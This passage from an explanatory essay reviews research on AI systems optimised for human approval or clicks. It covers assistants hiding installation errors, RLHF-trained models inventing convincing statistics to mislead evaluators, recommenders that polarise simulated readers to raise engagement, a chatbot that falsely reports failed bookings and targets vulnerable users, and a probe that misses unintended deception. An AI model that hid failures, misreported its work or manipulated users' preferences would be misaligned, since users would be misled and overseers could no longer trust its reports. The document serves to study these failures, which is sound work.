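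In an example with made-up values, the first package installs without trouble. Installing the second is worth 10 if it works, −5 if it fails with a visible error and −8 if the error is hidden. A hidden failure is worse because the user doesn't know she has a problem. Skipping the second package is worth 0. Half of all attempts to install it fail. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the assistant may have skipped it or hidden a failure. A trusting user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, so she values such a log at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8.

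| What the assistant does | True value, on average | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install, shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries to install, hides errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Skips the package | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Training on her feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these values, it keeps hiding them unless she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 62.5%, and few people are that suspicious of a log that shows no errors. In the paper's simulation of this example, the assistant switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

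Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where people overestimate the assistant's work by more than they would have overestimated the best possible assistant's work, and its feedback score is higher as a result. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant spends effort on looking good that it should have spent on the task. Their example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and uses all of it to describe last week's work in detail. This keeps the adviser better informed but leaves the student worse off, because they have no time to discuss what to do next.

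Their main theorem shows that at least one of these faults must occur if the assistant that looks best is not really the best, and the assistant that is really best does not look best. The theorem again assumes that each course of events produces one definite log. It holds because, for any assistant, how good it looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The assistant that looks best looks better than the one that is really best but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for it. Either people overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification, and neither requires the assistant to intend anything.

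A developer who knew exactly what users could see and what they believed might correct for their limited view, but the correction can fail even with unlimited data. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the user's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two cases, not the difference between them. When the researchers tried a corrected method on simulated users in four cases, it found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. They also note that a user who knows exactly how the assistant behaves, and reasons perfectly about it, gives correct feedback without seeing any log, but real users know the assistant mostly through its logs.

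The later version of the paper cites evidence from working systems, including OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. It also cites an experiment with human judges.

### Models that learned to convince their judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on feedback in the ordinary way and then asked people to check the answers. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

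For the reading task, the researchers used two preference models. A general one had learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and a specific one had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of how people checked the programs, since evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

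| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate. Before training, models often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or switched from arguing for one choice to arguing for the other. After training, they invented convincing statistics and kept their arguments consistent. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training got past the evaluator while passing 26.8% of the full set of tests. The one written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but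 failed the evaluator's first test.

The reward probably caused this. When the researchers trained models on real correctness in a control experiment, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often. Laziness does not explain the result, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models' training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

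The evaluators worked under hard conditions, though. On the reading task, they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the feedback training, when random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. With the specific reward, their error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than chance. The models had only about seven billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards, and the study provides little evidence about evaluators who have a whole afternoon or an AI assistant to help them. The programming result is also less surprising, since the reward copied a weak check and the models learned to pass weak checks. The reading result with the general reward is more troubling because public votes of this kind are a normal source of training data.

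The study combines two of the causes. Evaluators could see the whole passage but had no time to read it properly, so in effect they saw only part of it. Their approval was both what training imitated and what the researchers recorded afterwards. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch a bad proxy by looking at a few outputs, and that this fails here because developers have the same human limits as the evaluators. In Gui's more recent experiment, however, the commands that the coding models ran showed that they had hunted for leaked answers, which a correct final program would not have shown. Records of how a system reached its answer can reveal failures that the answer alone does not, provided somebody keeps the records and reads them.

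### Slow harms and changed standards

Some harms are too rare or too small for a test to find. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users of a chat service have a personal crisis in a given month, and that a new model raises this to 11. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 more people in crisis every month. In a trial with 5,000 users, the expected number rises from 5 to 5.5, which no analyst could distinguish from chance. The harm can therefore be missed even if the machine deceives no one. A larger trial would detect the increase if the developers knew which harm to count.

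Slow harm also gives people time to investigate. Clarke argued that human institutions are open enough that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a police system for managing crime figures. He worried that machine learning systems would be harder to inspect. Rohin Shah replied to his post that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers with them should make little difference. He added that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Today's AI assistants answer such questions, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues is a reason not to judge those answers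 by how convincing they are.

The claim that people change their standards has the least evidence. Wen and colleagues did not test it, since their evaluators judged answers from both versions of a model without knowing which was which, and the design gave them no time to adapt. The GPT-4o users evidently kept their standards. Users sometimes give good ratings to chats that researchers consider disempowering. A change in standards could explain this, but so could ordinary persuasion, or a harm that hadn't appeared when the user rated the chat. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the same people thought before they started using the system.

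### Would anyone really fail to notice?

Much of the debate about Part I is over whether people would see the trouble coming. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post by Grue_Slinky, describes how George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems in the 1940s, used it to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. On this view, people apply every new tool too widely at first and stop when the results are silly.

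The post further objects that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s, with no apparent sign of the predicted trouble. It also questions why ease of measurement should be singled out, since machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty with cause and effect, that could be turned into equally alarming stories.

Failures are harder to observe when a system acts before anyone has reviewed its plans, or when its bad output looks good. Dantzig had neither problem, because he could read his menu before he ate it, and 500 gallons of vinegar was an obvious mistake. In an exchange with Christiano, Ngo compared the rise of machine reasoning to the rise of machine strength, which had not taken control of the future away from people. Christiano replied that physical power serves one long-term goal about as well as another,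 whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others, in particular those that resemble the rewards used in training.

Grue_Slinky's objection from lack of evidence was good at the time but is weaker now. Defenders of Part I often cite social media feeds, but Christiano does not think Facebook's feed steers the world towards political polarisation in any meaningful sense, and compares it to a toaster steering the world towards more toast. Sycophantic assistants and coding models that look for the answers are better examples. They still fall far short of what Christiano describes, because somebody found the fault in each case.

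Ngo's own objections are broader. He thought a slow catastrophe would produce unprecedented support for stopping it. He doubted that institutions are under much pressure to optimise measures, since politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising national income. He also argued that a police system able to hide its failures from determined opponents would need general reasoning. A machine that capable could probably also learn vague goals, so it would no longer be limited to goals that are easy to measure.

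Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit Part I to narrow systems. He also argued that people, firms and governments with measurable goals tend to outcompete the rest and so control more and more resources. Ngo answered that this applies only where success depends on somebody monitoring the numbers, and that a company that maximises revenue growth may go bankrupt. Ngo later withdrew part of his criticism because he had misread the scope of the claim, and said he was more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it.

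Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about checking. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that trains a system from the more demanding checks that people make after releasing it. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying a powerful system's effects, and since nobody would have trained the system on their findings, it would have had no practice at fooling them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers will look for training methods that produce good results on the demanding checks, which are their best estimate of what they want. He also saw a deeper difficulty: a system whose goal is to help and a system whose goal is to look helpful may both pass a check that lasts a year. They agreed that the outcome depends on how training generalises to new situations, which Christiano called a wide-open empirical question.

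Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, complained in the comments on the original post that Christiano's wording hid the story's ending, in which AI systems control military force. A journalist at Vox had read Part I as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman also doubted that the visible signs would stay reassuring for long. Christiano had written elsewhere that a machine trained to produce videos people rate highly might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied to Shulman that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages at which a weaker AI system could spot the hints, so developers who tried at all would probably prevent the cruder failures. He thought the videos would still look fine when things had gone wrong, and that seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people.

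Shulman expected the halfway state to be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the ending, and that the period he describes in Part I might last only about a year before an outright takeover. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The concession about timing also weakens Ngo's case, because researchers who need several years to study a system's effects would finish too late.

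### What would count against a claim of hidden failure?

A claim of hidden failure is empty if good and bad results both count as support for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this sort of complaint about arguments for AI catastrophe in general. Their company, Mechanize, is a target of those arguments, and they say the critics offer no standard version to respond to. A commenter on the essay objected to counting only empirical evidence. That objection is fair as a defence of reasoning in advance, but someone who says that a particular system is failing now, out of sight, is making a factual claim and should explain what would show it to be false.

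A clean audit is evidence against a hidden failure to the extent that the audit would have found one. Suppose the chance that a system is failing unseen is 30%, and an audit catches 80% of such failures but wrongly reports a failure in 10% of sound systems. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%. If the audit instead catches only 10% of real failures, the same rate at which it raises false alarms, a clean result leaves the chance at 30%.

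The catch rate therefore has to be measured on the kind of failure the method is meant to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. A developer who relied on the earlier result would have wrongly taken a clean report as good evidence that such a model was not misleading people.

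When the measure being optimised is also used to detect failure, the natural test is a second measure that plays no part in training or in the decision to release. If both rise together, that is evidence against hidden failure, at least until developers start choosing models by the second measure. When evaluators see too little, an auditor can examine the full record of a random sample of tasks without a time limit. If the auditor's verdicts match the evaluators' quicker ones, the quicker ones are probably sound. To detect harm that is slow or thinly spread, researchers need large groups of people who get the new system later than everyone else, and a list of outcomes fixed in advance. To detect failures hidden by a change in their own standards, people could write down before they start using a system what they would regard as a bad result, then judge their lives against that text a year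 later.

None of these tests can detect a failure that consists of facts beyond human understanding, which is how Christiano describes the last stage of Part I. Unaided people could neither confirm nor refute that claim by observation at the time. The steps leading to that stage are easier to test. He predicts that scores and purposes will diverge as optimisation gets stronger, and that repairs will become harder for people to find without machine help. If expensive audits of successive generations of AI systems showed the gap shrinking, and people could still explain how they had narrowed it, that would be good evidence against him.

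## Does an optimiser have reason to change what people want?

In every example so far, people have wanted the same things throughout. The woman with the scheduling assistant valued her free time before and after the assistant took it, so she could tell that she had lost something. But a system that deals with the same person day after day can also raise its score by causing a preference shift, a change in what that person wants. Someone who has come to want whatever scores well might not report any loss.

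Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms have reason to change what people want. Most people would assume that a feed built to maximise clicks shows users things they like, but Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." zdgroff quotes this passage in a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calling the claim bold and surprising and asking for evidence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from a similar sentence in the book, in which the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

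Simple arithmetic shows that a feed could gain in this way, but it is much harder to find out whether any real feed has learned to do so.

### How a change of taste can pay

Suppose a feed can show two kinds of content. Content A gets 0.6 clicks in every round. Content B gets only 0.3 in the first round because the user doesn't much like it, but seeing it changes his taste, and it gets 0.9 in every later round.

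| Rounds | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Over n rounds, A yields 0.6n and B yields 0.3 + 0.9(n − 1), so B has the higher total once there are more than two rounds. A system that looks only one round ahead picks A every time, because A leaves the user's taste unchanged and the next round presents the same choice. If the rounds never end and the system discounts later clicks by the factor γ from the first section, B has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.5.

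The system's objective counts a click the same whether it comes from the user's old taste or his new one, so changing his taste can raise the system's score even though nobody instructed the system to do this.

In this example the user ends up keener than he was, but Russell's claim requires only that he become easier to predict. Suppose a man wants politics on half of his evenings and cookery on the others. He clicks 90% of the time on whatever he is in the mood for and 10% of the time on the other. If the feed cannot predict his mood, the highest click rate it can get is 50%. If he came to want politics every evening, it could get 90%, even though he would like politics no more than before and would have lost his interest in cookery.

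### Incentives that a system does not act on

A feed may perform better if it changes its users, yet never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise a system's performance. A present incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. For a feed that looks one round ahead, the incentive to show content B is present but hidden.

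The paper's title refers to changes that a system causes in its own data. A feed can cause such a change by altering its users' interests or driving some of them away. If developers score the feed on how accurately it predicts clicks, its score improves when users whose clicks are hard to predict leave.

To test whether making a system short-sighted works as a safeguard, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent should ignore the next round and defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did so.

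The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own objective still ignored the future. Agents that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier moves, so they scored better and the outer layer copied them. In another test, a Q-learning agent with γ at 0 and no outer layer kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its moves seldom changed from one round to the next, so cooperation tended to coincide with good rounds and the agent overestimated its value.

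They also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked their recommendations visited less. The outer layer made the recommender more accurate, and it made readers' interests change faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak system may be harmless in this respect while a stronger one trained the same way is not. The researchers built the changes in interest into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify them, but not how large they are on a real site.

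Companies do something similar to the outer layer when they test several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the best figures. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, but their reasoning seems to apply. Even if each version is optimised only for the next click, the company could end up choosing the one that changed its users the most.

The proposed remedy was to rotate the agents among several copies of the environment, so that no agent would benefit later from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the games but not on the simulated news site.

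### Polarising a simulated reader

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term user tampering for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both students, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Any realistic model must therefore include opinions that the recommender does not record. What people read can change those opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so a recommendation can affect the recommender's reward by changing the reader's opinions.

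The existence of that path does not prove that a recommender uses it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This standard is hard to test because nobody can observe that other world directly, though researchers can get much closer in a simulation.

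One simulation had left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources and offered each reader 30 articles in turn. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Showing a partisan reader an article from the opposing side raised the reader's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies the findings of studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarised.

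A Q-learning recommender trained on five such readers learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing reader, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying his views, mostly by offering centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mainly showed him right-wing articles. He rarely clicked on these, but they hardened his views. It then gave him left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategy on partisan readers who were not in its training data. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whose views it could not usefully change.

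Tampering gained the recommender little. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten articles, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. A company that avoided tampering might therefore give up very little revenue. But the recommender learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it, so a small advantage was enough. They used a form of Q-learning that is mathematically guaranteed to approach the best strategy. Large commercial systems use versions without that guarantee and might never find the tampering strategy.

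Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, argue that designers should estimate how a recommender will change its users before they deploy it. In simulations, they compared an ordinary recommender with one that paid a penalty for shifting preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* includes scores for both recommenders according to different versions of the simulated user's preferences:

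| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences as the recommender changed them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's preferences at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences he would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender looks better only to the users it has changed, so a company would choose it only if it surveyed its customers at the end rather than at the start.

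### Whose preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, again with Russell as a co-author) studies this problem in general. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that aims to satisfy Alice has to choose between what she wanted when she gave the first instruction and what she wants now.

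The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning scores every outcome with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace this function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The designer still has to decide which θ to use when scoring each event.

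The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not. He initially rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing the next one at +100. If the feed stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

| Judgement the system maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans for more than two steps |
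| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps someone who already believes in conspiracies believing |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with having no system | Leaves him alone |

The judgement at each moment matches how feeds count clicks, and it produces the same pattern as contents A and B. The system loses 100 once, then gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and one action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead is to change the person. In the example of A and B, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

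The judgement at the end is closer to how developers train chat assistants, because a rater scores an answer after reading it, by which time the answer may already have flattered or misled her.

If the system relies on a record of Bob's initial judgement, it gains nothing by changing his mind later, but it can still change him as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

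Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it does have a reason to show clickbait, which gets a click now even though it reduces the user's trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can therefore remove the incentive to show clickbait while creating one to convert users like Bob.

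The safest of the eight objectives compared requires that every version of the person be at least as well off, by his own judgement at the time, as he would be without the system. Among the policies that pass, it selects one under which no version could be made better off without making another worse off. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Another option is to let designers pick one set of preferences to treat as correct. This works well if they choose well, but it requires someone to decide what Bob ought to want.

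A formula that uses only the rewards can't distinguish good teaching from manipulation. Suppose that content B is opera instead of conspiracy theories. A man is bored by his first evening of it, grows to love it, and is glad for the rest of his life that somebody made him go. The rewards are still 0.3 and then 0.9. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

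Whether a change in preferences respects a person's autonomy depends largely on how it came about. A person who comes to like opera by listening to it and thinking about it has kept his autonomy, whereas one whose feed picked whatever would wear down his resistance has lost some of it, even if both end up liking opera. Krueger and colleagues want systems that have no incentive to change people's preferences, rather than systems with an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a better model would include people's preferences about how their preferences change, so that someone could object to a kind of influence as well as to its result.

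They don't think the problem is hopeless. People help friends whose wants are changing, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of which wants should count. But a friend doesn't normally earn more by changing someone in one direction than in another.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from what other people have made, a chat assistant writes its own material and can tailor each sentence to the reader. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what such an assistant learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About six months after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for which it had used ratings of this kind.

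They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different openings, which covered four kinds of use:

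- In therapy-style chats, users who badly wanted to do something harmful gave good ratings to encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to put the user off the trip.
- In advice chats, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
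- In political chats, the assistant learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice, since it is unrealistic that everyone would. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A tester who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2%. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored the same as the original.

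The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training improved scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking chats, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder for a judge to object to and for a user to notice. It asked questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

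Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but this is not quite what Russell claims. Their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In the therapy and political chats, the assistant exploited wants and opinions that users already had. The advice chats come closest to content B, since the assistant influenced what the user did and then benefited from higher ratings. When the researchers tried to train over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They expect better methods to change that, but their experiments do not show a language model giving up approval now to reshape a user for later.

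A sceptic could also object that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the assistant learned what they had arranged for it to learn. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but reply that their argument needs only a few real people who rate in this way. They also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval made models better at misleading real evaluators. They add that user ratings are riskier than those of paid raters because a user reveals a good deal about herself as she talks, whereas a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

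Later work has taken up the question in other settings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study models that compete for audiences and describe a growing body of research on training language models with simulated users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised assistant gradually shifts a user's wishes in a commercially useful direction and then appears to be serving them. The paper argues that this could happen but gives no evidence that it has.

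### Being able to persuade is not a reason to persuade

There is now strong evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated.

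| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

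The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. The results show what a system can do when given that goal, but not that a system trained to earn clicks or good ratings would adopt the goal unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures efficacy (how far a model's manipulation changes what people believe and do) separately from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques), since a model could score high on one and low on the other. Its tests covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United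 Kingdom and India.

A system's ability to persuade still matters to Russell's argument because it affects how many clicks the system loses while changing what the user wants. Content B loses 0.3 clicks in the first round because the user doesn't like it yet. A system persuasive enough to avoid that loss would gain from B by the second round instead of the third. Training might then pick up an incentive that was previously too weak. Persuasion also need not damage autonomy, since someone who changes her mind after reading 294 words of accurate and relevant facts may have done so for reasons of her own.

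### What happens to people who use real feeds?

Researchers have looked for the effects of real feeds by running audit accounts and by changing what volunteers see. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), researchers logged automated accounts in to Twitter twice a day for about three weeks around the American elections of November 2022. Each time, they collected the first 50 posts from the algorithmic feed and the first 50 from the chronological one. Researchers can use this comparison to see what the algorithm adds or removes, but not whether it changes attitudes, because nobody is reading the posts.

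YouTube audits also do not test whether recommendations change viewers' tastes over time. In one of the most careful, which Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published in 2024, automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some then followed only YouTube's recommendations, while others went on copying what the users had watched. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan material, and the difference was greatest for heavy viewers of partisan videos. This counts against the popular claim that recommendations push people towards extremes, but the study does not test whether years of recommendations had already shaped the tastes reflected in the copied histories.

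The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or other main attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

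Experiments on X (formerly Twitter) have found that reordering a feed can change users' attitudes. In a study that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025, a browser extension reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing users fewer posts hostile to political opponents warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more such posts had the opposite effect. But the researchers chose the order, so the experiment provides little evidence about what X's own algorithm was doing.

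*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers randomly assigned active X users to either the platform's own feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the platform's became more engaged, and their political opinions moved in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of the other side). The platform's feed favoured conservative posts and political activists over traditional news outlets. People exposed to it began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed.

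This asymmetry matters for the Facebook and Instagram results. Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithmic feed, a change that had no comparable effect on X. If a feed changes people mainly when they first start using it, and the change lasts, then removing the feed later will have no visible effect. The 2020 experiments are good evidence that a few months without the algorithm does not undo any effects it had, but weaker evidence that it had none. The platforms, years and users also differed, so this explanation may be wrong.

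The X experiment supports part of Russell's argument, because it shows that a feed can raise engagement and change political opinions at the same time. But the change in opinions may have been a by-product. If activists' posts get clicks, a feed that optimises only for the next click will show more of them, and some readers will come to agree with them. The direction of the change fits this explanation at least as well as tampering. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender pushed left-wing readers to the left and right-wing readers to the right, because that made each group more predictable. On X, opinions moved in one direction overall, and affective polarisation did not change.

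None of these studies could have isolated a learned strategy of changing users, because none varied how the algorithm was trained. They compared one feed with another, or with a copy of a user's habits. To test Russell's claim, a company could train two recommenders on the same data, one to maximise only the next click and the other to maximise clicks over several months. It would randomly assign new users to one of the two and survey their interests before they started and at intervals afterwards. If Russell is right, the recommender with the longer horizon should get fewer clicks at first, as content B does, and its users' interests should change more.

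Even that result could have other explanations. A recommender also loses clicks early on when it tries unfamiliar material to find out what someone likes, and one with a longer horizon may get more clicks later because it avoids clickbait. To test for this, the company could train a third recommender with the same horizon on simulated users whose tastes never change. It would still have to learn what its users like and keep their trust, but it couldn't get more clicks by changing their tastes. If the recommender trained on real people changed their interests more than this one did, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to do so.

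## What do studies of AI use show about people's agency?

Much of the evidence so far comes from theorems, simulations, and models that researchers trained in order to see what would go wrong. Records of ordinary use are more direct evidence of what happens to people, but they are harder to interpret, because a machine can leave someone worse off without a faulty objective. For example, a driver who follows a satnav for ten years may forget how to read a map, even if the satnav chose the best route every time.

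A fixed objective is to blame if a system does harm because the harmful behaviour scores well, and a better objective would have changed what it did. By contrast, the driver merely relied on a tool that worked. Some cases lie in between, such as a homework assistant that gives a pupil every answer. It does what she asks, but an assistant built to maximise what she can do alone next year would often refuse.

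### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

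Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland when it is full of endangered species. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of time, and submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her view.

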